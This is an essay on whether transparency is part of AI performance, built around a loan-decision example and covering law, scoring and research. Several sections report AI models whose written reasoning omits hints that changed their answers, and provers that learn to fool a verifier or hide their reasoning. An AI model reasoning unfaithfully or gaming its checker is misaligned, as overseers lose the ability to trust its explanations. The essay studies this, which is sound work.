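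*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how many of their written steps 16 leading models needed to reach their answers. Claude Opus was 86 to 96 percent accurate on six tasks, although no more than 15 percent of its steps were necessary on any of them. DeepSeek-R1 needed its steps, but in Young's experiment it failed to acknowledge about a quarter of the hints that had changed its answer. An unnecessary step can still be real, because a model may have two ways to reach an answer and need only one of them. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12".

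Automatic measures of faithfulness can rate unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected cases in which models got a problem wrong, then switched to the right answer after a hint they didn't mention. On the multiple-choice problems, a standard measure tended to rate the reasoning in these cases as more faithful than the reasoning on problems the models had solved without help. The two sets contained different problems, so difficulty may explain part of this result.

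A method can also get a perfect score on the hint test without improving the rest of the reasoning. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that its method scores 100 percent if the model always gives the same output for the same input and a second model correctly detects whether the explanation credits the hint. Judging by its name, the method removes a hint that the explanation doesn't credit and asks again, so the answer can no longer depend on that hint. This would be useful to a lender worried about one particular note, but it wouldn't show whether the other steps in the reasoning affected the answer.

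Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may exaggerate the problem, but reply that even a moderate rate of omission is dangerous when people rely on the reasoning. It seems that reasoning that omits a hint can still have some value, but that readers can't assume it includes the cause they most need to know about.

### When an unfaithful explanation improves the score

An explanation can persuade people even if it is not faithful, and persuasion can look like good performance. In the loan example, officers using the opaque model accept 962 of its 1,000 recommendations and make 902 right decisions. Suppose the lender adds fluent explanations that have nothing to do with how the model works. Officers stop overruling correct recommendations, but they catch only 10 of the 100 errors instead of 20. They accept 990 recommendations and make 910 right decisions.

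A lender that measured either acceptance or *F*, the share of final decisions that are right, would see a clear success. In this case the decisions really do improve, but with these catch rates, the explanations help only while the model is right more than about 83 percent of the time. If a recession cut the model's accuracy to 80 percent, officers would make 820 right decisions with the explanations and 824 without them, and they would be less likely to notice that something had gone wrong.

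If only faithful explanations count as transparency, the definition that lists transparency as one part of performance still works, but transparency becomes harder to score. Young's two scoring methods gave Qwen3.5-27B 68.3 and 98.9 percent on the same cases. If the lender used such a rate as its transparency score, with a weight of 0.10, the choice of method would affect the performance score slightly more than the three-point difference in accuracy between its two models.

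The claim that transparency leads to better decisions loses some of its best evidence, because the maze routes and quotations that helped people check an answer didn't show how the AI had reached it. The claim is stronger for developers who want to repair a system. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, then writes in its reasoning that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the reasoning would look for a fault in detection and miss the error in classification.

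Whether a minimum level of transparency has to include faithfulness depends on its purpose. If officers only need to confirm that a refusal is justified, a sound argument from the applicant's file is enough, even if the system reached its recommendation another way. If they have to check that no refusal rests on another bank's decision, they need to know what the system relied on. A points score meets that requirement because the total determines the decision, but the written reasoning of current language models doesn't reliably meet it. The lender could still use a language model to write a letter explaining the score to the applicant in plain words, since an officer can check the letter against the score before sending it.

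## Is an explanation owed even when it improves no outcome?

Suppose the lender has a north branch and a south branch that use the same opaque model and make the same decisions. The same kinds of people get loans, the same share of them default, and appeals succeed equally often. The north branch tells every refused applicant the real reasons, while the south branch tells refused applicants only that the answer is no. The branches perform equally well by any measure of final decisions, yet many people would feel that the south branch had treated its applicants badly.

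If they are right, transparency can't count only as performance, because a large enough gain in accuracy can make up for the loss of anything that counts only as performance. In the weighted sum that gave transparency a weight of 0.10, the opaque loan model scores higher than the interpretable one once its accuracy passes about 93.7 percent, even though applicants still get no reasons for its decisions.

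Mittelstadt notes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that philosophers of science treat understanding as good in itself, apart from its uses in auditing or debugging. But something can be good without being owed to anyone. A loan applicant might enjoy learning how the lender's model works, yet the lender has no duty to satisfy her curiosity. Philosophers who think the lender does owe her reasons base that duty on something more important than curiosity.

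### Four arguments for a duty to explain

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, begins with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the state arrests and finally kills without anyone telling him the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know, and he can't show that the court has made a mistake. Vredenburgh says that he lacks informed self-advocacy, which means being able to influence the rules, to plan so as to meet them, and to get mistakes and unfairness put right. Her argument has four premises:

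- A right limits what decision-makers may do. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest from a standing threat, do so better than the alternatives, and come at a cost that is justifiable to everyone.
- People have such an interest in informed self-advocacy when they can't realistically avoid an institution that has power over them.
- Opaque rules and algorithms threaten that interest.
- Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, at a tolerable cost.

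She concludes that people have a right to explanation. To show that evidence alone isn't enough, she describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the employers used personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red". Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family to help them. They may learn that a score or a credit record counted against them, but they will struggle to argue that it's irrelevant unless they know why the employer thinks it matters.

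Vredenburgh thinks the applicant should learn the rules, the main reasons for them, and what generally helps people to meet them, but she doesn't ask for an account of the computation. She thinks this places little burden on a lender, because the lender can keep its complex model and describe it with simpler rules. This is the weakest step in her argument, because simple rules that imitate an opaque model can be false in the way Rudin warns about, and Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful. If no simple rules are faithful to the model, the lender has to change it, and the right to an explanation may then reduce accuracy.

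Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of people who can't do the same to you. He argues that good results aren't enough to justify it. Unless the need is overwhelming, powerful people must also follow proper procedures and have the right to use their power, a right he thinks comes from the community's authorisation.

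He then argues that neither condition can hold in secret. He imagines a town that lets a computer choose 1,000 special litter constables at random, tells only them, and keeps no record. A constable who orders you to pick up someone else's rubbish can't show that she is one, so it's doubtful that she has given you any reason to obey. The town has therefore failed to give her authority. Lazar concludes that people who exercise power through AI must be able to explain their decision systems to a reasonably competent citizen. That citizen should be able to find out who authorised the system, what rules and data it uses, and whether it treats like cases alike.

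They owe this explanation mainly to the political community, and only partly to the refused applicant. An army can therefore explain its AI-assisted decisions to elected representatives in private without explaining them to the enemy. This also means Lazar offers the loan applicant less than he first seems to. He holds companies that govern on the public's behalf, such as platforms enforcing copyright law, to much the same standards as the state. But he says the standards of proper procedure may not apply to companies with ordinary market power, which the public merely permits, and a lender choosing its customers is probably one of these.

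In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) focuses more on planning. People shape their lives by working towards goals, so they need to know what counts in decisions that could change their lives. An opaque system hides this and so reduces their autonomy. Vaassen imagines GOV-1, a system that uses a questionnaire to pick candidates for every government job, and picks them better than any committee or rival program. Candidates can ask for a human review, and the government is accountable for mistakes. But a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work on her grades, go abroad for a year or stay in the student union. Vaassen adds that she is less responsible if she fails, because she had no reliable way to act on her intention.

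She needs to know patterns that hold in most cases, for example that hardly anyone gets a job without a degree, but she doesn't need to know the network's weights. Vaassen thinks researchers may be able to find these patterns by comparing inputs with outputs, but he says they must check case by case whether this is reliable.

The last argument, which Buijsman attributes to Chan, concerns medicine. Doctors owe patients care that works and that respects their dignity and autonomy. To give such care, doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or treatment. A doctor can't explain an opaque system's output, so she shouldn't normally rely on it. Chan makes exceptions for patients in desperate need and for cases where the doctor can confirm the answer herself, as a writer can with a spellchecker's suggestions.

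### When the outcomes are identical

Part of Chan's argument depends on results, since a patient who understands a grim diagnosis may be more likely to accept it and persist with an unpleasant treatment. That part no longer applies if patients recover equally well whether or not they are given reasons. The part about respect still applies, because a patient who doesn't know how a recommendation balances a longer life against pain can't make that choice for herself.

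GOV-1 isn't quite a case of identical outcomes, because the government gets the best staff but the student may spend three years on the wrong subject. Suppose instead that two students make the same choices and both get jobs, one because she knew what the system rewarded and the other through lucky guesses. Vaassen can say that the lucky student had less control over her life. In a similar example from Lazar, someone who follows a horoscope and happens to do well is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

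Most people would probably agree. But a critic who cares only about outcomes could agree too, because across thousands of students, bad guesses would lead some to waste years. The example may show only that one student's good luck is a poor measure of a system's outcomes.

Trials make a better case for a right to an explanation. Buijsman cites Meyerson and Mackenzie, who hold that defendants must have a chance to be heard even if the court would reach the right verdict without hearing them. A court that convicts a guilty woman without letting her speak wrongs her, although its verdict is correct. The applicant at the south branch can make the same complaint, even if she would have found nothing wrong in her file.

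Lazar's argument holds up best when an explanation improves no outcome, because the wrong he describes doesn't depend on a bad decision. He argues that if citizens can't tell whether the state is treating them as equals, then it isn't, however good its decisions are. He says people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. He grants that people may be right to choose an unexplained medical treatment because it works better, since trials can measure its effects, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the same thing. But these conditions often fail when a government or a company uses AI to predict how people will behave.

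We have some reason to distrust these intuitions. In real life, people who refuse to explain themselves often have something to hide. Our dislike of secrecy may come from experience of bad outcomes, and may persist even when we imagine a case without any. Lazar himself expects that people with illegitimate power will seldom use it wisely for long. *No right to an explanation* denies that people have such a right in most cases, including for specific bureaucratic decisions. Other critics point out that people can't fully explain their own decisions either. Lazar replies that an institution can describe its procedures, evidence and stated reasons without knowing what anyone was thinking.

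Even if people have a right to an explanation, other considerations can outweigh it. In the loan example, the interpretable model's lower accuracy means 30 more wrong recommendations per 1,000, including some that deny loans to people who would have repaid. Someone who loses a loan because the lender chose a less accurate model may have a stronger complaint than someone who is rightly refused and never learns why. The case for the right is therefore strongest where providing explanations reduces accuracy only slightly, as is often true in lending. A right still differs from a factor in a total score, because when better average outcomes outweigh it, the people who received no explanation still have a complaint, and the lender should look for another way to answer it, such as a human review.

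### Is it enough to describe the system?

A lender might meet much of this demand without explaining any individual score. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò have proposed what they call design publicity, summarised in Ganapini's *Transparency as design publicity* (2021). Developers disclose the system's goal, how they translated it into mathematics, the values and trade-offs they built in, the data and tests they used, and how well the system meets its goal in practice. Buijsman (2024) makes a similar proposal that also covers biases and how well human oversight and appeals work.

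The lender could publish that its model predicts default within two years and does not factor in how profitable a customer would be. It could add that the model is wrong for 10 percent of all applicants and 14 percent of self-employed ones, and that a fifth of appeals succeed. (The details are invented.) Citizens could then object to the goal, or to the higher error rate for the self-employed. This would largely satisfy Lazar, who mainly wants the powerful to explain their systems, but also wants explanations of individual decisions to be available if the stakes are high enough.

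Disclosing GOV-1's purpose and error rate would not tell Vaassen's student what to study. Similarly, a refused applicant could learn that the model is wrong about one applicant in ten without learning whether it is wrong about her. Buijsman concedes in his 2026 paper that a system can be acceptable as a whole and still make a mistake about one person, who needs to know its reasoning to challenge it. Loi and colleagues doubt that counterfactual explanations show whether a decision is justified, but Ganapini would keep them alongside the disclosures to help find problems.

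### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman thinks that current methods can't properly explain opaque systems, so a strict duty to explain them would keep them out of every high-stakes decision. He proposes a duty to explain the decision instead. Whoever is responsible for it should be able to give the full reasons without referring to anything the opaque system calculated. In his examples, a health insurer whose employees judge doubtful claims without AI meets this requirement, as does a sepsis tool that only suggests tests. Buijsman considers this a strong reason to look for such arrangements, but he doesn't call for a ban on all others.

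The proposal answers most of the procedural arguments well. An employee who rejects a claim can hear the customer's side and tell her why she lost and what standard she has to meet. The proposal also reduces the problem of unfaithful explanations, because the person who gives the reasons also made the decision.

Automating only the approvals works less well when applicants compete for something scarce. An insurer can pay one claim without rejecting another. But suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and can afford only 700 loans. The model approves 600 automatically, and officers choose 100 of the remaining 400. The applicant the officers rank 101st can be told clearly why they preferred others in her group, but not why 600 people never had to compete with her. The model contributed to her refusal, and the officers' reasons leave that out. Buijsman says nobody needs to contest the insurer's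 approvals, but this applicant has good reason to contest the lender's automatic approvals.

### Transparency in European law

A law can require transparency as a means to something else, such as better oversight. It can make it a condition that a system must meet before anyone may sell or use it. Or it can give the affected person a right to it, whether or not an explanation would change anything. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does all of these. It lists high-risk uses of AI, including scoring people's creditworthiness, and four of its articles matter most here:

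| Article | What it requires | Who benefits directly | How it treats transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The lender can interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, with instructions that state its accuracy and limits | The lender | As a means to proper use, and a condition of sale |
| 14 | People can oversee the system, understand its limits, resist the habit of following it, and overrule or stop it | The officer | As a means to preventing harm |
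| 15 | The system is accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose | Everyone who depends on it | As separate from accuracy, though the instructions must state the accuracy |
| 86 | The lender explains the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | The applicant | As a right |

The Act covers transparency and accuracy in separate articles, so it doesn't define transparency as part of accuracy. But Article 13 requires transparency so that people can use the output appropriately, which is close to the causal version of the claim that transparency is part of performance. Article 13 doesn't require an interpretable model or set a minimum score. Articles 13 to 15 are all mandatory for high-risk systems, so a developer can't make up for an unintelligible system with extra accuracy.

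Only Article 86 gives the applicant an explanation. Vaassen, drawing on the legal scholar Fink, complained in 2022 that the draft Act required transparency towards the organisations using AI but not towards the people affected. The final Act partly fixes this by letting an applicant ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that she believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She doesn't have to show that the decision was wrong. The explanation she gets is closer to Buijsman's explanation of a decision than to an explanation of the model.

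Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. It is less clear how the delay affects Article 86. That article is outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but it applies only to systems that the chapter classes as high-risk, so applicants may find it hard to use before December 2027.

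People subject to automated decisions can already use the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives them access to "meaningful information about the logic involved." *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a right to explanation. Vaassen, following Wachter and colleagues, considered the provision vague and worried that a company could escape it by giving a person a minor role in the decision.

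The EU's Court of Justice has since reduced both worries. Its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21) held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what a person subject to an automated decision must be told (C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too low. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the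 result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation. A company that pleads trade secrecy has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The explanation is owed as a right, since it doesn't depend on whether the assessment was accurate. The Court said its purpose is to let people use their other rights to state their view and contest the decision, which is close to Vredenburgh's reasoning. The explanation must give the principles actually applied, so a sensible justification that played no part in the score wouldn't be enough.

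### Credit and medical software in the United States

American credit law has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she didn't reach the qualifying score isn't enough. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored. Under the official commentary, the lender must disclose the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if its connection with repayment isn't clear to the applicant.

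The applicant therefore has a right to a faithful explanation, even if the lender uses a more accurate model. But the explanation may have very little detail, because under the commentary the lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against her. This doesn't meet Vredenburgh's standard, because an applicant who knows that the age of her car counted, but not why anyone thinks it predicts default, will struggle to argue against the rule.

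The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that they apply in full to complex algorithms. A lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying its model is too complicated, or tick the nearest box on a sample form if that box doesn't give the real reason. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. Whatever weight the two circulars still carry, they only interpret the law. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing guidance can't remove it.

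Some medical software can avoid regulation as a medical device only if it is transparent. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is exempt if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, so a program like the one in the Swedish breast-screening trial would count as a device however good its explanations were.

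The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept the test of independent review when it revised its guidance in January 2026, but it relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It had previously treated such software as a device. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option makes clinical sense and the software passes the other tests.

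A program that fails the test of independent review can still be sold if its maker follows the rules for medical devices, which for riskier products means giving the FDA evidence that they are safe and effective. The maker of an opaque program can therefore offer evidence of performance instead of reasons that a doctor can review, a substitution that credit law doesn't allow lenders to make.

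## Can transparency be scored and optimised together with accuracy?

Stated confidence is a form of transparency that a lender can score and improve along with accuracy, because the lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid and can compare this with the probabilities the model gave.

### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability of an event and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

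Suppose two systems answer questions and are each right 80 percent of the time. One always states that it is 80 percent sure:

0.8 × (0.80 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.80 − 0)² = 0.160

The other always states that it is 99 percent sure:

0.8 × (0.99 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.99 − 0)² ≈ 0.196

The two systems are equally accurate, so the second scores worse only because it is overconfident. A developer can also train a model on this score without encouraging it to exaggerate its confidence. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

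To see where a score comes from, group the answers by stated confidence. The score is then calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty:

- Calibration is the average squared gap between the confidence stated in each group and the share of that group's answers that were right. Lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share. Higher is better.
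- Uncertainty is the overall share of right answers multiplied by the share of wrong ones.

A third system, also right 80 percent of the time, shows why resolution matters. It assigns 95 percent confidence to half its answers and 65 percent to the other half, and the answers in each half are right at the assigned rate.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
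| Always 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Always 99% | 0.036 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.196 |
| 95% for half, 65% for half | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.160 | 0.1375 |

The first system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The third system makes 200 errors in every 1,000 answers, and 175 of them are among the 500 answers with the lowest confidence, so an officer with limited time can check those first.

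The Brier score can mislead when it measures a system's confidence in its own answers. A system that is right only 20 percent of the time and always states 20 percent scores 0.160, the same as one that is right 80 percent of the time and always states 80 percent, so the lender has to look at accuracy too. The lender can avoid this problem by scoring the predicted probability that each applicant will repay. The uncertainty term then depends only on how many applicants in the test data repaid, which is the same for every model. A model can get a lower score only by being better calibrated or by better separating people who repay from people who default. The lender gets one number that covers both accuracy and calibration without having to choose weights for them, but that number doesn't cover explanations.

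### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Developers usually grade language models in a way that discourages them from expressing uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. Kalai and colleagues argue that this grading is one reason models still state falsehoods confidently after the later stages of training, which should have taught them not to.

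OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same work, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

Ranking the models by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gives almost three times as many wrong answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini does answer, it is right about 46 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for o4-mini.

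Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, the expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*, so a model does best by following the instruction. With *t* at 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point. gpt-5-thinking-mini would then score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51. The ranking reverses once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 of a point. The comparison is rough, because nobody had told the models about a penalty. A model that refused every question would score 0 and beat both, which is reasonable if a mistake does as much harm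 as a right answer does good.

Stating the threshold matters because users want different levels of caution. A model can adjust its caution to a stated threshold, but without one it will do well under some penalties and badly under others.

The changes would have to be made to the tests that developers care about. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide suggested that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. OpenAI argues that adding a few specialised tests won't help much while hundreds of others reward guessing. Recording abstentions, as SimpleQA does, isn't enough either. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says an ideal model gives as many right answers and as few wrong ones as possible. However, anyone can still quote the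 accuracy figure alone.

Readers can't make up for this by looking for doubt in a model's wording. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones, so about three-quarters of the errors were not hedged. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56. Some questions left out information needed to identify what they were about. The models attempted 471 answers to such questions, but only 27 of those answers mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed.

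But a model doesn't have to be very capable to be honest about its limits. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows some Māori has to work out how likely its answer is to be right.

### Why explanations are harder to score

A lender can compare a model's stated probability of repayment with whether the borrower repays. There is no equally simple way to check whether an explanation has made a model understandable, so researchers use substitute measures. A developer who optimises one of these measures may not improve understanding.

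The easiest substitute is to ask the users. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of such methods, offers a questionnaire in which people rate an explanation from 1 to 5 on points such as whether it seems complete and whether it tells them how to use the system. It defines satisfaction as the degree to which people *feel* they understand, and warns that they may feel satisfied when their understanding is incomplete or wrong. People sometimes overestimate how well they understand complicated systems, although asking them to explain the system in their own words can correct this.

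A better test is to give officers new applications and ask them to predict what the model will recommend, and to say why and how sure they are. The lender can apply the Brier score to these predictions. But if the model approves 80 percent of the applicants in the test, an officer who understands nothing about it can be right 80 percent of the time by always predicting approval. Using equal numbers of approvals and refusals would remove that advantage. Even a good test of prediction doesn't measure everything the lender cares about. In the experiment with New York flats, people got better at predicting the model but worse at catching its large mistakes.

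Another substitute is the size of the model. For a decision tree, a developer can add a penalty for size to the training objective:

error rate + *λ* × number of end points

If *λ*, the penalty for each end point in a decision tree, is 0.005, another end point is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by more than half a percentage point. This penalty is a practical way to optimise accuracy and simplicity together, and among trees of the same kind, smaller ones are usually easier to follow.

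Counting a model's parts doesn't work for comparing different kinds of model. A tree might have seven end points, a linear model 23 weights, and an additive model 12 curves, and there is no natural way to convert one count into another. In their benchmark, Billa and colleagues use sparsity for linear models and tree size for trees as rough stand-ins for interpretability, but they judge the methods mainly by predictive performance because they know of no consistent and objective way to compare interpretability across different kinds of model. A lender that needs to compare a tree with an additive model could give both to its officers and run the prediction test.

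Human ratings of explanations carry a more serious risk. Gilpin and colleagues cite Herman's warning that people are strongly biased towards simple descriptions, so researchers who rely on their ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users can't understand its limitations.

They recommend judging an explanation method at several levels of detail. In an invented example, one method's three-factor explanations let officers predict 85 percent of the model's decisions, and its ten-factor explanations 90 percent. A second method achieves 80 percent with three factors and 97 percent with ten. The first method is better for an officer with one minute per application, and the second is better for an auditor with an afternoon. A single transparency score would have to rank one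 method above the other for both users.

Measures of whether an explanation gives the real reason are no easier to use as a target, because two ways of scoring the same language-model reasoning can give very different results.

### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI avoided some of these problems by measuring whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems and write out their solutions.

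In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first rewarded a model only for reaching the correct answer. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors with the highly optimised solutions as with less optimised ones. Their judgement suffered most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

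The researchers then put checkability into the training itself. They used a large model, the prover, to write solutions, and a small one, the verifier, to judge them. The verifier typically had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. Each round had two steps:

1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including solutions that the prover wrote in earlier rounds.
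2. Train the prover to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for *incorrect* solutions that convince the verifier.

The sneaky role makes the verifier harder to fool, so the helpful prover can't rely on tricks to convince it. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answers were right. The prover learned to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, and the researchers stopped each round once its accuracy had fallen below 20 percent. This is the problem Herman warned about, except that a small model took the place of the human raters.

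With both roles, the prover became more accurate over the rounds, and people got faster and better at judging its helpful solutions. By the end, they could check its work about as well as before training. Its accuracy improved about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60 percent for the prover and 80 percent for the model trained only for correctness.

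As in the loan example, someone who checks the answers might still do better with the less accurate model. The experiment can't settle this, because the contractors judged whether solutions were correct but didn't use them to make decisions.

The researchers also tested the method on only one, fairly easy set of problems, and it needs known correct answers for training. It failed when the verifier was as large as the prover or only a ten-thousandth of its size. A checkable solution justifies the answer but may not explain how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues accept this, and say that correctness matters more when the stakes are high. They also caution that rewarding a model's own reasoning for looking acceptable can make that reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to hide what it is doing.

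Kim and Lee suspected that the tax arose partly because the same text had to both solve the problem and explain the solution. They therefore trained one model, the solver, only to be correct, and a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The solver was 57.0 percent accurate and the translator 56.9 percent, so the tax almost disappeared. Their own version of the original method reached only 22.3 percent.

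This result is promising, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check the translations. They also suggest that the older method may have done badly partly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. And they call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, which is a much weaker standard than describing how the solver got there, because the translation could use an entirely different method.

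In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning helps a weaker model solve the same problem. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on mathematics, science and logic problems, gave a small model progressively more of each, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. Overall, reasoning from more accurate models helped the small models slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39.

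The pattern has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third of the 12 models for accuracy and first for how much its reasoning helped, although GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked eleventh for help. Accuracy and this kind of legibility tend to conflict but don't have to. This study also had no human participants, and a small language model may need different help than a person would.

### One score, a minimum or separate figures

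Suppose the lender has to choose one of the two OpenAI models in the SimpleQA comparison to answer officers' questions about its lending rules. Assume that each model would do as well on those questions as it did on that test.

The lender could combine right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into one score. If each right answer saves 10 euros, each wrong one costs 50 and an abstention costs nothing, the lender would lose 1,080 euros per hundred questions with gpt-5-thinking-mini and 3,510 with o4-mini. It should buy neither, at least until it has tried instructing them to answer only when they are more than 83 percent confident, the break-even point at these prices. A combined score works well here because right and wrong answers can both sensibly be measured in money. It is also useful in training, where a developer needs a single number to optimise.

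Systems that behave differently can get the same total. A model that gave 12 right answers, 24 wrong ones and 64 abstentions would also lose 1,080 euros, but officers might stop using an assistant that answered so rarely. The score is much less reliable when it includes something with no obvious price, such as an officer's understanding, because it then depends on a weight someone chose.

The lender could instead set a minimum standard, such as no more than 30 wrong answers per hundred, which the newer model meets and o4-mini doesn't. But a model that never answered would meet it too, so the lender also needs a minimum number of right answers. A pass doesn't show how far a system exceeds the standard, and a result close to the limit may be partly luck. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true error rate of 26 percent would fail roughly 15 percent of the time by giving more than 30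 wrong answers.

A minimum transparency requirement fits best when a system that falls below it would be unusable or unlawful, for example where credit law requires lenders to give the real reasons for a refusal. It also needs a test that measures what the requirement is meant to achieve. If the minimum is an average satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, a developer can meet it by making the explanations more pleasant to read.

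The last option is to report separate figures, as SimpleQA does with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. This works when people disagree about how to measure transparency or need it for different purposes. For example, Roytburg and colleagues rank 12 models on each of five measures, including the length of a model's reasoning, how much it repeats itself and how well it helps a weaker model. No model is in the top three on all five. Gemma-3-12B writes the shortest reasoning, which might suit a person reading it, while Kimi-K2-Thinking's reasoning might suit a developer who wants a small model to learn from it or check it.

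Separate figures can still rule out some choices without any weights. GPT-OSS-20B is more accurate than DeepSeek-R1-Distill and ranks above it on all five measures, so a buyer who cares only about these things has no reason to choose DeepSeek-R1-Distill. In most pairs, neither model is better on everything, and the buyer has to decide what matters most. Given separate figures, she may make that decision without realising it by looking only at the first number, which is usually accuracy. She can guard against this by writing down what she needs before she sees the results.

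She should also ask whether the developer trained the system on the same measure it reports. If so, a high score may show only that the system has learned to satisfy the test, as the prover did when it learned to convince the verifier of wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues trained their models against a small verifier but tested them with people, which makes their result more convincing than the verifier's scores alone.
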